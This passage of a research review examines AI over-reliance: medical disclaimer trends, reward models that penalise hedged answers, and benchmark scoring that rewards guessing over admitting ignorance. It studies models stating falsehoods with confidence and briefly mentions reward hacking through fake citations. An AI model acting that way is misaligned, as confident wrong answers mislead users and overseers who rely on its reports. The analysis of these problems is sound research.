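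This evidence supports the distinction more strongly than the proposed use. Negatively worded questions can form a separate factor partly because people answer them differently from positively worded ones, and remembering more doesn't necessarily help people spot a bad diagnosis. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that there are few empirical tests and that much work on the two dimensions repeats common-sense assumptions.

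The alternative is to keep the single scale of calibrated trust that Mehrotra and colleagues use, but rate trust separately for each task. A person who seems both trusting and distrustful may have different expectations for different tasks. For example, they might trust a translation program to convey the general meaning of a contract but not to translate every negation correctly.

A single scale doesn't measure users' discrimination, but neither does a distrust questionnaire. A suspicious person may still be suspicious of the wrong answers.

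Results from Peters and Scharlau fit the simpler view. They asked participants to rate trust and distrust separately, then compared the ratings with how much AI advice had changed each person's performance. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38 with the change in performance) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26). Distrust therefore looked much like low trust, whereas healthy distrust should have protected people from wrong advice without reducing their gains from right advice.

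These correlations don't rule out a separate distrust dimension, because each rating came from a single question and people may have treated "distrust" as the opposite of "trust". A better test would ask several questions about trust and several about distrust before people start work. If, among people with equal trust, distrust helped predict who catches errors while still accepting correct advice, it would be useful to measure distrust separately. Without such evidence, one trust scale and separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are enough to judge a dampening method. Researchers who already use the 12-item questionnaire can still report its distrust items separately, which would help test the idea with almost no extra work.

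## Why developers seldom lower their users' trust

Researchers have studied over-reliance under other names, but chatbot developers have largely stopped stating in medical answers that the chatbot is not a doctor, which is one of the simplest ways to lower trust.

In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured the change by testing models released from 2022 onwards (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They gave language models 500 common health questions, and models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions. Each model received every question or image three times. The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so advice to see a doctor did not count.

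| Models released in | Disclaimers in answers to questions | Disclaimers in answers about images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers to questions, and without it that year's average would be only about 1 percent. The 2025 figure for images looks wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, so the average for that year's four models should be about 10 percent.

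The decline is clearer among OpenAI's models, whose rate for health questions fell from 26.3 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent with GPT-4, 14.7 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5. But Sharma and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces, so their count would miss a permanent notice beside the conversation in an app.

### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Counting advice to see a doctor as well as disclaimers gives a very different result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. They found such advice in 97 percent of the 908 answers, and the models adapted it to the patient's condition. All but 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent queries told the patient outright to see a doctor.

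The two studies tested some of the same models. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89 percent of its answers in the second explicitly recommended seeing a doctor. The questions also differed, since Reis and colleagues chose patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone, for whom a referral is the natural answer. The two results are still compatible, because models can stop describing their own limits and continue to recommend doctors.

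A referral sends the patient to someone who may catch the chatbot's mistake, but gives them no reason to doubt the chatbot in the meantime. A patient who reads "see a doctor if it gets worse" may rely entirely on the chatbot's description of what "worse" looks like.

### A notice behind a button

Google puts AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a Guardian report published in the Irish Examiner, found that users saw a disclaimer on health summaries only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but said that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention when appropriate.

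People who stop at the summary will never see the notice. Sonali Sharma, who also led the study of disclaimers, told the newspaper that a complete-looking summary discourages people from reading further. The report didn't measure how many people click the button, though Google could easily do so.

Google has also withdrawn some AI summaries instead of adding warnings. It removed those for two searches about normal liver test results after the Guardian found misleading information, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). Like a lockout, this prevents over-reliance on the removed summaries without changing users' trust in the remaining ones.

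OpenAI has made a written commitment on uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that under its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. The page compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
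|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

When the newer model answered, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the older one. Declining to answer therefore removed many errors that users might have accepted. But more than half of its answers were still wrong, so users would need some sign of which ones to doubt.

### Commercial reasons

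Sharma and colleagues could not determine which design changes caused the decline in disclaimers, because developers don't publish how these features work. The companies' possible motives are therefore hard to prove.

The most obvious reason is revenue, which depends on people using the product. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, suggests that companies competing for users might drop disclaimers to win more trust. This is an outsider's conjecture, but it fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which first-person hedges improved decisions but made people less willing to use the system again. Based on that result, a company that wanted to maximize use would choose unhedged answers, even though they led to more mistakes.

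Users also tend to dislike delays and extra steps, as the ratings of cognitive forcing suggested. Checking for uncertainty can also cost the company more. Wei Xing argues in a ScienceAlert essay that computing costs favour fast, overconfident answers over slower, uncertain ones. For example, one method of catching errors has the model answer twice and compare the answers, which takes three runs instead of one.

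Much of the harm from overtrust, by contrast, falls on other people. Jalil Richardson, whom police jailed after a false facial recognition match, was not a user of the software. Reis and colleagues note that doctors remain legally liable for their patients' outcomes even when AI informed their decisions. If a developer bears little of the harm from such mistakes, it has less reason to spend money or lose customers to prevent them.

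Improving accuracy may also make warnings seem unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the correlation does not show that developers removed disclaimers because accuracy improved.

Better accuracy does not guarantee that a model can detect its remaining errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. All were overconfident. The best-calibrated, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning had the worst calibration, although its accuracy was comparable.

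### Raters who mark down doubt

Training can discourage hedging even if nobody at the company intends it. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, which measured how often people rely on answers with different phrases, also examined how a reward model and human raters judge such phrases. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedges, and they chose plain answers slightly more often than those with added certainty.

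*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of a pair. An ideal reward model would favour high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models it tested still preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer contained a hedge. A correction significantly reduced the bias in all of them, so developers who want to keep useful hedges have at least one technical way to do so.

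### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compete on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. These errors would occur even without benchmarks.

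Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because of how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

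They propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a probability p of being right:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90 percent sure can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure can expect to lose 0.6.

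The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful change. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

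| Model | Right, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, even though it prevented more wrong answers than right ones. When the instructions offered half credit for declining to answer, every model scored better with the safeguard. The paper acknowledges that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model that does well under stated rules may still misjudge the stakes without them.

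In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation for hallucination. They argue that language models continue patterns in text and cannot internally detect when a statement lacks a basis in fact, so better scoring cannot eliminate hallucination. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

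They have a point that incentives cannot supply missing knowledge (Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to pretraining), but their claim that a model cannot decline to answer without an external mechanism is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. Even if "I don't know" is only another learned pattern, it helps users when it mainly replaces wrong answers.

A narrower objection is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate their effects by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and treats its own experiments as a complement to their theory. The incentive argument therefore explains why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of it would stop if the reward were removed.

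### The developers' case

Developers have legitimate reasons to avoid warnings. Repeated warnings annoy people, lose their effect, and may deter people from accepting useful help. In the data Berger and colleagues combined, people lost far more by ignoring correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged identical medical advice more critically when they believed AI was involved. They also warn that cautious referrals could send people to doctors unnecessarily.

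The benefit of a general disclaimer is uncertain too. Reis and colleagues cite one study suggesting that disclaimers alone barely change what users think and do, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

Reducing errors can also do more good than warning about them. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and users accept 60 of them. A warning that lowers over-reliance from 60 to 45 percent leaves 45 accepted errors. Halving the number of wrong answers leaves 30 if users still accept 60 percent of them, without leading users to reject more good advice. But users may trust the improved assistant more. If they accept 90 percent of its 50 wrong answers, 45 errors get through, as many as with the warning.

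Developers therefore have a strong case against adding the same sentence to every answer, but a much weaker one against showing a specific message when an error is likely. They are well placed to test such messages because they can compare versions among their own users.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties on this subject cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and limitations, including known circumstances that may reduce its accuracy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias.

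These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant may never see them. Neither article sets a maximum rate of over-reliance. Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category.

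California requires reminders in two narrower cases. Since 2025, AB 3030 has required health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt, which makes sense only if the reviewer doesn't overtrust the AI.

Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A teenager can know that a chatbot is not human and still believe everything it says, and neither California law requires companies to disclose an error rate.

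### Disclaimers written for courts

A disclaimer meant to limit liability gives the company evidence that it warned the user, so broad wording is useful because it covers every possible error. A disclaimer meant to improve users' decisions needs to identify particular errors, because it succeeds only if users accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Google tells users in a notice that the summary is "for informational purposes only" and that "AI responses may include mistakes". The notice could help Google show that it warned them, but it gives them no way to find a mistake. Tesla's defence in the "Autopilot" dispute also relied on how often drivers read its warnings, which doesn't show how they drove afterwards.

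The same disclaimer can protect the developer from legal claims and users from trusting the system too much, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it works. To find out, the developer has to compare people who saw the disclaimer with people who didn't. If lawyers approved the text but nobody made that comparison, nobody knows whether it protects users.

### What would change the incentives

If developers published over-reliance rates, buyers could compare products by how often users accept their errors. Suppose two diagnostic assistants are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Doctors accept 60 of the first assistant's errors but only 25 of the second's, and they reject equally few of each assistant's correct diagnoses. The products look the same to a buyer who sees only their accuracy. Developers would also have to publish under-reliance rates, which measure how often users reject correct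 output.

A hospital or government department could make such figures a condition of purchase. It could also require a trial with its own staff, repeated after major updates, because a message that helps specialists might confuse trainees. Large buyers have the most leverage because losing one costs the developer a whole contract, whereas losing a single user costs it one subscription.

Independent testers should choose the cases and the definitions, because a developer could otherwise test its warning on errors that anyone would notice. The share of Grok 3's answers with a safety message could be zero or 89 percent, depending on how the tester defines such a message and which questions the tester asks.

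Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm. Suppose a warning would save users £50,000 a year but cost the developer £30,000 in cancelled subscriptions. A developer that pays for none of the users' losses would lose money by adding the warning. If it had to pay for two thirds of them, the warning would save it about £33,000, more than it would lose in subscriptions. But if courts accept any displayed notice as a defence, greater liability could produce more notices that nobody reads. Developers would have a reason to write better notices only if their defence depended on evidence that the notices changed what users did.
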